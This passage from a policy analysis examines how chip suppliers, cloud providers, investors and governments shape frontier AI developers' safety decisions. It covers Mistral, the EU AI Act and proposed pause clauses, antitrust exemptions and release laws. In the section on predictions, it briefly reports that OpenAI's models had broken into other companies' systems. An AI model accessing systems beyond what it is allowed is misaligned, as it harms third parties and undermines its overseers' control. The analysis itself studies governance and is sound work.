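| Operator | Mistral | |
| Chips | | Nvidia designs them and Taiwan's TSMC makes them |
| Capital | An EU-backed fund, ASML, French banks | Samsung, American funds, British and Japanese banks |
| Sales channels | Mistral's own services | American clouds, above all Microsoft's |

Mistral's main site is in an existing Eclairion data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, according to Vucense. The site has 44 megawatts of capacity. A second French site, at Les Ulis, adds 10 megawatts for answering customers' requests and was due to be fully working by September 2026, according to W.Media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026). Dagens PS's *Rekord* reports that Mistral and the Swedish company EcoDataCenter are spending €1.2 billion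 on a 23-megawatt data centre in a closed paper mill in Borlänge, Sweden, and plan to open it in 2027. No American company or agency controls the land or electricity at these sites. But Woodward and Rogoyski point out that European industry pays roughly twice the American price for electricity, so every training run costs more.

Mistral also operates the machines itself. It offers a European service for its newest model, Large 4, that it describes as independent of other digital suppliers and subject to European law (Mistral). The service uses no American cloud provider that a US court could order to hand over customers' data. But subcontractors outside the chosen region may receive limited data, according to Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). Mistral also has an American office and offers to process requests in the United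 States, so a US court might claim authority over Mistral directly.

Every AI chip Mistral lists for its cloud is Nvidia's, and it can't switch to a European supplier because no European company sells a comparable chip in quantity. Scaleway, another French cloud company, is also expanding with Nvidia and AMD chips, according to CNA's *Scaleway to open Nvidia-powered computing site in Copenhagen*. If the US government stopped chip shipments to France, Mistral couldn't buy more chips or replace its old ones with newer models, and it would probably fall seriously behind within a year or two.

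Europe could threaten to retaliate by withholding ASML's machines, which TSMC needs to make Nvidia's chips. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to use such strengths to obtain guarantees of supply. But withholding the machines would take effect too slowly to be a useful threat, and ASML itself depends on American parts.

Mistral's capital is more mixed. Samsung led a €3 billion investment round in September 2026, together with an EU-backed fund, according to Euronews (2026). The round valued Mistral at €21 billion. The American investors General Catalyst and a16z also took part (Latham & Watkins, *Latham Advises General Catalyst and a16z*, 2026). Seven banks, five of them French, had lent Mistral $830 million in March. The loan pays for 13,800 Nvidia chips, according to Laurent's *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (2026). No American investor is known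 to have asked Mistral to change a safety policy.

Microsoft used to rent computing power to Mistral and is now becoming its customer. In July it agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure so that its own cloud customers can use Mistral's French data centres, according to Dastin's *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*. American money is therefore helping to fund a European supply of compute. If Microsoft did not renew the contract, Mistral could be left with expensive machines and no customer for them. Microsoft's customers would also still have an American provider, even with their work running in France.

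Mistral says most of its customers run its models in their own data centres or cloud accounts. If an American cloud company stopped offering Mistral's models, customers with their own machines could keep using them, though Mistral might lose new business.

### How Mistral compares with the largest US developers

Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%, according to estimates in Libnanews' *Artificial intelligence*. The gap between individual companies is even wider.

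| | Mistral | US company |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in autumn 2026 | 54 megawatts at its two French sites | 1,700 megawatts (SpaceX) |
| Planned for the end of 2027 | 200 megawatts | At least 13,000 megawatts (SpaceX) |
| Chips at the largest site | 13,800 | About 550,000 (SpaceX's Colossus 2) |
| Spending on compute | About $4.6 billion for its current programme | $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 (Anthropic) |

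SpaceX has about 31 times Mistral's capacity and would have 65 times as much at the end of 2027 if both companies met their targets. Elon Musk's forecasts are often too optimistic, but even half of the 13,000 megawatts he forecasts would keep the ratio about where it is now. Anthropic's bills over 24 days come to as much as the cost of Mistral's whole programme.

Mistral wants up to 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. At Borlänge, it and its partner are paying about €52 million per megawatt. At that price, a gigawatt would cost €52 billion, or 17 times what Mistral raised in September. Mistral therefore sells capacity before building it, in what it calls European Compute Units. Customers commit to pay over several years in return for computing time on machines that Mistral builds. The first five buyers include ASML, the shipping company CMA CGM and the French state investor Caisse des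 Dépôts. Almost none of the promised gigawatt exists yet, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026).

This arrangement makes Mistral answerable to its customers and its lenders. If it stopped training for safety reasons, it could use its own machines to serve customers without needing an American cloud provider's consent. But it would still have to repay its loan, and a long halt might deter the companies whose commitments are meant to finance the next data centre.

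### What middle powers can achieve

The June order led European governments and companies to ask how much AI they could control themselves. In response, Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish running a model from training one. Running capable models for a state's ministries, power grids and hospitals costs tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. The state needs machines on its own territory, staff to operate them and a stored copy of a model's weights. A foreign government then can't switch off the model in use, though it can still withhold the next one.

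A fallback model doesn't have to be domestic. Mistral offers its customers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. But downloading a model is easier than running it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running its Kimi K3, so a ministry that has saved the weights but bought no machines can't rely on the model as a fallback.

Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no state can afford to train models at the frontier's pace. They cite estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, and that a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Few researchers know how to train such models, which is a further obstacle. A state that paid for this once would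 have to spend far more a year or two later to keep up.

Cheaper training doesn't solve the problem either. Better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always afford to build last year's model, but attackers may be using a newer one. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore regard an older model as a useful minimum for cyber defence, but still want governments to negotiate access to the newest ones.

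Pooling money has a limited effect. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Together they would have fewer chips than Colossus 2 has today, all of them imported. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite an index of national AI projects by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. About 70% of the projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A country that replaces an American cloud with a national data centre full of American chips has mostly shifted its dependence from cloud providers to chipmakers.

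The best counterargument is Mistral's Large 4, which was trained from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in about two months, according to Franzen (2026), *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, and Mistral's announcement. That is about 5.5 million chip-hours, or $27 million at an assumed price of $5 an hour, excluding salaries, failed experiments and later training. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the model came within a point of the Chinese GLM-5.3 on two measures of coding ability, but ranked only fifth among open-weight models on a general index. Many countries could afford such a run. Being some months behind would also matter less if progress at the frontier slowed.

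Large 4 shows that training a good model costs much less than keeping up with the leaders, so middle powers have more choice than the billion-dollar figures suggest. It doesn't refute Woodward and Rogoyski's narrower claim about the frontier's pace. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in the summer of 2026 that the company did not yet have the best language models, according to CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT z Paříže se přejmenoval a do kasy přiteklo 72 miliard*. People with the necessary skills are also hard to hire. Mensch came from Google DeepMind and his two co-founders from Meta. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that progress may level off but think it imprudent to plan on that, since earlier forecasts of a plateau have repeatedly been premature.

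### What EU law demands of the largest models

The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, including by trying to misuse them, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the models and the machines they run on from cyberattacks. Publishing the weights under an open licence doesn't exempt a systemic-risk model from these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

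The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. Large 4 probably exceeds this. Each of the 3,800 chips it was trained on can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so two months of training would pass the limit if the chips averaged more than about a fifth of full speed, as they usually do in large training runs. The safety duties therefore probably apply to a European company with 54 megawatts as well as to its much larger American competitors.

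A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, which is only for systemic-risk models, is the most demanding:

- The developer writes a safety framework and uses it to assess four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation.
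- It reports its findings on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for AI, and normally has independent outsiders evaluate the model.
- It reports a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the weights, within five days.
- It goes ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to Arab48. In 2025 xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still meet its duties under the EU AI Act and show in some other way that it does.

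The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring until December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It kept the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, though models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply.

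Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and have a model taken off the market (高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). At Anthropic's recent pace, 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. Few developers would change course to avoid a fine of that size if a model were lucrative enough, so the power to remove the model is the stronger threat.

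The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. Some were about safety, security and outside evaluation, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It has not yet announced a fine. The Commission did not have these powers in July, when Hugging Face was broken into. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had found out about the break-in from a company blog post.

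It is too early to tell whether the Act has changed what Mistral does. Mistral offered Large 4 through its own service on 6 October but held back the weights for three weeks while security specialists and public authorities tested the model. Mistral did not attribute the delay to the Act, and it used the time to train the model further. The model's score on a test of computer work rose from 28% to 41%, so the delay probably did Mistral little harm. Mistral had received its failing grade from the Future of Life Institute that summer, a year after it agreed to sign the code.

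### How Mistral lobbied

Mistral opposed rules of this kind while the EU was writing the Act. Mensch argued in 2023 that the law should regulate products built with AI rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, also campaigned for lighter rules. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct for models in place of binding duties. Germany had its own AI company to protect, so it is unclear how much Mistral influenced the proposal. The final Act kept the binding duties but exempted smaller open models from some of the paperwork.

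Mistral had presented itself as Europe's alternative to the American companies, and some members of the European Parliament felt misled when it announced a partnership with Microsoft two months after the political deal on the Act. In July 2025 Mensch joined the heads of Airbus, ASML and other European companies in asking for a two-year pause in the Act, including its duties for general-purpose models. About a week later Mistral said it would sign the code. The Omnibus eventually delayed the duties for high-risk uses but not those for general-purpose models.

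Mistral's *European AI*, a policy paper from April 2026, proposes a special EU visa that would let AI researchers and engineers start work after a 15-day procedure.

No supplier or foreign government is known to have pushed Mistral to fight the safety duties. Mistral feared that compliance would be more expensive for a small company than for its large American rivals. That worry about competition is reasonable, but it means Mistral's weak safety record reflects its own priorities at least as much as its dependence on Nvidia.

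### Why moving the servers doesn't help

The Act applies to any company that places AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Cooley notes. If Mistral moved all its servers to Virginia but kept selling to customers in the EU, its duties under the Act would not change. An American developer that offers its model in the EU has the same duties even if it has never owned a server in Europe, and it must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact.

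Publishing weights for anyone to download also counts as offering the model in Europe. A developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU in its licence, as Meta did with some of its Llama models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product and sells it in Europe anyway takes on the developer's duties.

A developer can avoid Europe's requirements completely only if it stops offering the model to Europeans. It can do this for one model at a time, so it might release a new model in America first and in Europe once the required tests are finished. The delay would cost it some months of European sales, much less than leaving the market would. A developer that does the tests before its first release also protects its American customers, because it usually sells the same model everywhere.

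## What the cases have in common and which theories they fit

In these eight cases, developers had far more money at stake with suppliers than with governments, but only a government demonstrably made a developer change a model's safeguards.

| Case | Who had power | Means | Cost and time to leave | Did a safety choice change? | Direction of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute contracts | Amazon, Google and other suppliers | Minimum payments | About $70 billion for Amazon | No known change | None known |
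| OpenAI and Microsoft | Microsoft | Exclusive supply, rights to the models, job offers | Over five years to end exclusivity, later a $250 billion order | Probably overridden in India in 2022; the 2026 pauses went ahead | Less caution |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | SpaceX | Notice clause, Musk's threat to reclaim machines | 90 days, and perhaps $7 billion to $12 billion for an emergency move | No | More caution, as Musk defines it |
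| The Pentagon and Anthropic | US Defense Department | Supply-chain-risk designation | At most $25 million a quarter in direct contracts, plus unknown sales to contractors | No | Less caution |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US Commerce Department | Export-control letter | Many months to rebuild abroad, with new models | Yes, Anthropic added a stricter filter | More caution |
| Chinese developers | US and Chinese governments | Export controls, purchase bans, content rules | Years, until Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's | No clear example | More caution, but only about content |
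| The Gulf | UAE government and its companies | Land, power, purchases, investment | Little for OpenAI until it signs a lease | Anthropic accepted Gulf money; no change to a model's safeguards | None known |
| Mistral | US government and European Commission | Chip supply; power to remove models from the market | No European chips to switch to; loss of European customers | Too early to tell | More caution, from the EU |

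Suppliers and governments pushed for more caution at least as often as for less. Relying on them can therefore make a developer more or less safe, depending on what they want. That can change after an election, or when Elon Musk changes his opinion of a competitor.

### The five predictions

Prediction 1 was that a developer able to switch suppliers within months will keep a disputed safety choice more often than one that cannot. No case tests this properly, because no supplier has publicly demanded that a developer drop a safety measure. The closest comparison is OpenAI before and after 2025. It had one cloud provider when it denied its superalignment team the promised compute, and several when it paused training twice in 2026. But OpenAI's own managers turned down the team's requests, and by 2026 its models had broken into other companies' systems, which gave it a much stronger reason to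 pause.

The prediction does not account for the test of GPT-4 in India, because a second cloud provider would not have prevented that test. Emerson's theory can explain it only if what OpenAI needed was Microsoft's restraint, which no other company could supply.

Prediction 2 is that suppliers press developers at renewals, when developers request capacity, and after unforeseen events. Microsoft's behaviour when OpenAI needed its support for the 2025 restructuring fits this prediction. Microsoft's gains were commercial, so they don't show that a supplier would demand a change in safety policy at such a moment. SpaceX's contract with Anthropic will provide another test from January 2027, when SpaceX is first allowed to give notice. No supplier is known to have won concessions contrary to a contract's clear terms, though this would be easy to hide when contracts are secret.

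The evidence is mixed on prediction 3, that developers who need money weaken safety measures before anyone asks them to. In 2025, Dario Amodei dropped Anthropic's refusal to take Gulf money because he thought the company needed the money to stay at the frontier. Anthropic replaced its safety policy in February 2026, the month of a $30 billion funding round. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a critic's list that describes the new policy as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop. The timing fits the prediction, but nobody has shown that Anthropic had investors in mind when it changed the policy.

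Anthropic's behaviour before its share sale counts against the prediction. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the October prospectus as disclosing that the company had delayed pretraining, the main training run, of a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A company worried about investors could have waited until after the listing to delay the run. Amodei announced on 30 November that the delay would last at least six weeks, and the shares rose about 7% that morning. An index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, though the delay at least didn't frighten them.

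Anthropic already had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments, so OpenAI is a better example of a developer short of money. OpenAI is on track to lose about $14 billion this year, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), yet it paused twice and scrapped a finished model.

The cases best fit Prediction 4, which is that a government can stop a foreign developer only through a company the developer can't quickly replace, and only with a suitable legal power. American control over Nvidia held Chinese developers back, but they could rent Nvidia's chips abroad until BIS wrote a rule against it in November 2026. The European Union is a partial exception, since it can ban an American model from its market without controlling any supplier, but the developer can still train and sell elsewhere.

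Developers' behavior also largely fits prediction 5, that they would move away from suppliers but argue with their home state. OpenAI spread its work across several clouds, though it first had to negotiate its way out of exclusivity. Anthropic sued the Pentagon in two courts and negotiated with the Commerce Department almost daily, and no frontier developer moved abroad.

The prediction also held that a home state backs down sooner if it needs the developer's models. The Pentagon could buy from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and it has defended its designation of Anthropic for nine months. In June it announced that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department, whose order had deprived American institutions of a valuable security tool, backed down after 18 days. However, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason,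 saying that the risk of the models falling into the wrong hands had changed. A state can also act inconsistently. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, adopted Mythos during the lawsuits.

### Mutual dependence and the use of threats

Mutual dependence helps explain why no large supplier has used its contracts to attack a developer's safety policy. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and SpaceX gets about a third of its revenue from the company. Some suppliers are also large customers. The New Republic reports that two businesses, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, which would be $3.4 billion in the third quarter. SpaceX may therefore be Anthropic's supplier, customer and competitor, and each company would lose both sales and supplies in a quarrel.

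These ties protect a short pause better than a long one. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the International Monetary Fund fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected: share prices would fall, debts would be harder to repay and promised revenue would never arrive. Amazon has no reason to punish a two-week pause, but it might resist a year-long one because a pause long enough to reduce Anthropic's sales could hurt Amazon as a shareholder, supplier and reseller.

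Governments and suppliers carried out only some of their threats. Musk has not reclaimed any machines. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, and within a month a judge blocked his ban on all business with Anthropic. The Pentagon excluded Claude from military work, but this cost Anthropic much less than the billions it had feared losing under the full measures.

The Commerce Department's export order worked far better than Hegseth's ban because it didn't depend on other companies. Hegseth relied on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia to cut Anthropic off, and their lawyers had time to read the statute and find that they didn't have to. The export order bound Anthropic directly, under threat of criminal penalties, and both models were offline the same evening.

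A threat can work without being carried out. OpenAI's board took Sam Altman back in 2023 because more than 700 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. Action against one developer can also influence others. Four days after the export order, the cloud analyst David Linthicum warned in Fortune of a "chilling effect" that might make OpenAI more cautious about its next release. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 later that month, though it hasn't linked this to the order.

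### Whether competition limits developers more

Developers themselves mostly blame their competitors. From Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi concluded that the company will accept outside evaluators unilaterally but will otherwise slow down only together with the industry. Employees of several developers made a similar point in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

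Willison (2026) summarises the letter's concern as intense competitive pressure combined with faster progress from automation. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it does not yet ask anybody to slow down.

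Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced.

Customers move quickly to new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. A six-month delay wouldn't necessarily cost it that much revenue, because many of these customers had upgraded from an older Claude and might have kept using it. But the figure suggests that a developer with nothing new to sell is in danger.

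For a long halt in training, Anthropic should prefer a pause by its competitors to free rent on its idle machines. If its compute suppliers waived all of that rent during a three-month halt, Anthropic would save at most about $5.7 billion. If it lost a third of its customers to competitors during the halt, it would lose about the same amount every quarter, perhaps for years. If every competitor halted too, Anthropic would still pay its full rent but would probably keep its customers.

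Contracts and competition also reinforce each other, because a developer that loses customers to a competitor can't reduce its fixed compute bills to match.

xAI and Meta own their compute, so if dependence on cloud providers were the main obstacle to caution, they should be more cautious than Anthropic and OpenAI. They do not appear to be. xAI received a failing safety grade when it had spare computing capacity, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. The comparison is rough because these companies differ from Anthropic in many other ways, but it favours competition or unwillingness as the explanation.

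Competition hasn't prevented every unilateral delay. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a good part of a several-month lead. Anthropic has also softened its condition that others slow down too. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that the company called for a globally coordinated slowdown in June, but by November it was delaying a training run on its own.

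Anthropic's need to lead is also less clear than the company sometimes suggests. The critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes the company as saying that "you can't do safety from second place". But Amodei (2026) concedes in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company that isn't the leader can still pull others towards safer practices "to some extent".

Competition probably explains more of the weakened safety commitments than suppliers or governments do. It fits Anthropic's acceptance of Gulf money and Mistral's lobbying against European duties, but it can't explain the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude or the shutdown of Fable 5. Competition is also hard to distinguish from ambition, because a company that simply wants to win will say its competitors forced it to race.

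### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with China. Anthropic committed itself at once only to the evaluators. Amodei's November plan turns the idea into five principles for a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out. It would apply only to frontier companies:

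- They would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
- Evaluators would get access similar to an employee's.
- A much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
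- Regulators could block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The plan doesn't set the thresholds.

Trump's adviser David Sacks had answered the September essay by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that because they are the frontier, they need neither permission nor an antitrust exemption to do so. If they insisted on their preferred rules first, he would see this as "another bid for regulatory capture", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years, and argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can easily afford but start-ups can't.

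Sacks is right that each company can slow down alone, and both have since done so. But he overstates his case by treating them as the only competitors, since Google and others could gain on them during a long pause.

The claim that the rules would crush start-ups is weaker. Anthropic's June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Small companies would be exempt, but a challenger close to the frontier would have to comply and could find it harder to catch up.

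A leaked draft bill gives better grounds for suspicion. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had shown Congress the draft, which would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model. The risk would have to be imminent and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. Such a bill would do little to keep competitors out, but it would spare Anthropic stricter rules, which is another kind of capture. By contrast, Amodei's November plan would let states demand more and leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

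Anthropic's self-interest is a reason to examine the plan closely, but it doesn't make the plan wrong. The waiting period would hold back Anthropic's research, which relies heavily on its models. For now Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly short and assumes six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait.

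Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

### What four remedies would change

A pause clause in a compute contract would let a developer postpone its minimum payments while it halts training for safety. The clause would help Anthropic little in the first three months of a halt, because Anthropic could probably sell much of the idle capacity to customers. It would help more in a long halt, or at a company such as Mistral, which has a loan to repay and far less cash. Postponing the payments is also much cheaper for suppliers than waiving them. At 8.5% interest, delaying $5.7 billion by a year costs a supplier less than $0.5 billion.

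But a developer with falling sales could call a commercial retreat a safety pause, so the clause would need someone independent to confirm the reason. Evaluators paid by the developer are a doubtful choice. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years for such work.

Limits on a supplier's power to terminate, such as longer notice or an outside panel that judges harm, would make Anthropic less dependent on Musk's goodwill. They would not have changed any of the eight outcomes, since no supplier cut off a frontier developer. They also would not protect a developer from sanctions or other government orders, which suppliers put ahead of their contracts. In India, OpenAI instead needed a clause barring Microsoft from using a new model until their joint safety board approved it.

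Legal cover for joint pauses would deal with competition more directly. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a joint promise to hold back products looks like a cartel's agreement to limit output. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. This legal risk is serious enough that *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on reducing it. The legislators who led the writing of three state AI laws have called on developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026), but their letter gives no protection from federal antitrust law.

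The Federal Trade Commission is one of the agencies that enforce that law, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has publicly described the developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. Six companies signed a safety accord with Trump in September, but AI Central notes that the accord has no enforcement mechanism or deadlines.

A narrow exemption could let companies agree on when to train and release models, while still forbidding them to discuss prices or divide up customers. Each company would also need to check that the others were keeping the agreement, which is the purpose of the embedded evaluators. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that these evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. An exemption also would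 not bind a company that refused to join the agreement.

Statutory release rules would bind such a company if it were American, so a cautious developer would lose less business to a careless one. They could also replace orders like the one against Fable 5 with published criteria, a duty to show evidence and a right of appeal. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) describes two bills. One, under negotiation in the Senate, would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The other, in the House, would let the Homeland Security secretary order AI products slowed down or shut off.

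Sacks warns that regulators with such powers would demand changes to what models say about politics. The worry has some basis, since Hegseth claimed a power over contractors' civilian business that no statute gave him. A law could reduce the danger by letting regulators block a model only for specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and by guaranteeing quick access to a judge. A court stopped Hegseth's widest ban in less than a month, but the Commerce Department withdrew the export order before any court ruled on it.

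Of the four remedies, a statute with these limits would change the most, because it addresses both competition and arbitrary government orders. But it would not affect a licence like Microsoft's or slow down Chinese developers.

### Missing evidence

Anthropic is the main subject of four of the eight cases and also appears in the one on the Gulf, largely because its prospectus and court case produced documents of a kind that other developers keep private. Anthropic is also unusually able to resist pressure. It has a lot of cash, its founders control most shareholder votes, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance investors' financial interests against its public purpose. A smaller developer might have accepted the Pentagon's terms quickly.

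The largest gap in the cases is the safety choices that developers abandon in advance. Suppose ten developers consider a limit on military use. Eight expect trouble and drop the idea without saying so publicly, while two adopt the limit, fight the government and win. The public sees resistance succeed both times, though only a fifth of the developers that considered the limit ended up with it. Amodei's message about Gulf money is rare evidence of a decision to abandon a safety choice in advance, and it became public only through a leak.

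More evidence may come from the Federal Trade Commission. AI Central reports that it plans to demand documents and compel executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify, though its investigation concerns how the companies disclose and contain incidents. Minutes of meetings where managers allocate compute would be more useful, especially if they recorded a safety proposal and the reason for rejecting it.

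Nearly all the evidence on compute contracts also comes from a period when chips were scarce. A developer that loses a supplier in 2026 may wait months for other machines. If suppliers build as much capacity as they plan, they will have to compete for customers, and a developer's threat to leave will influence them more.
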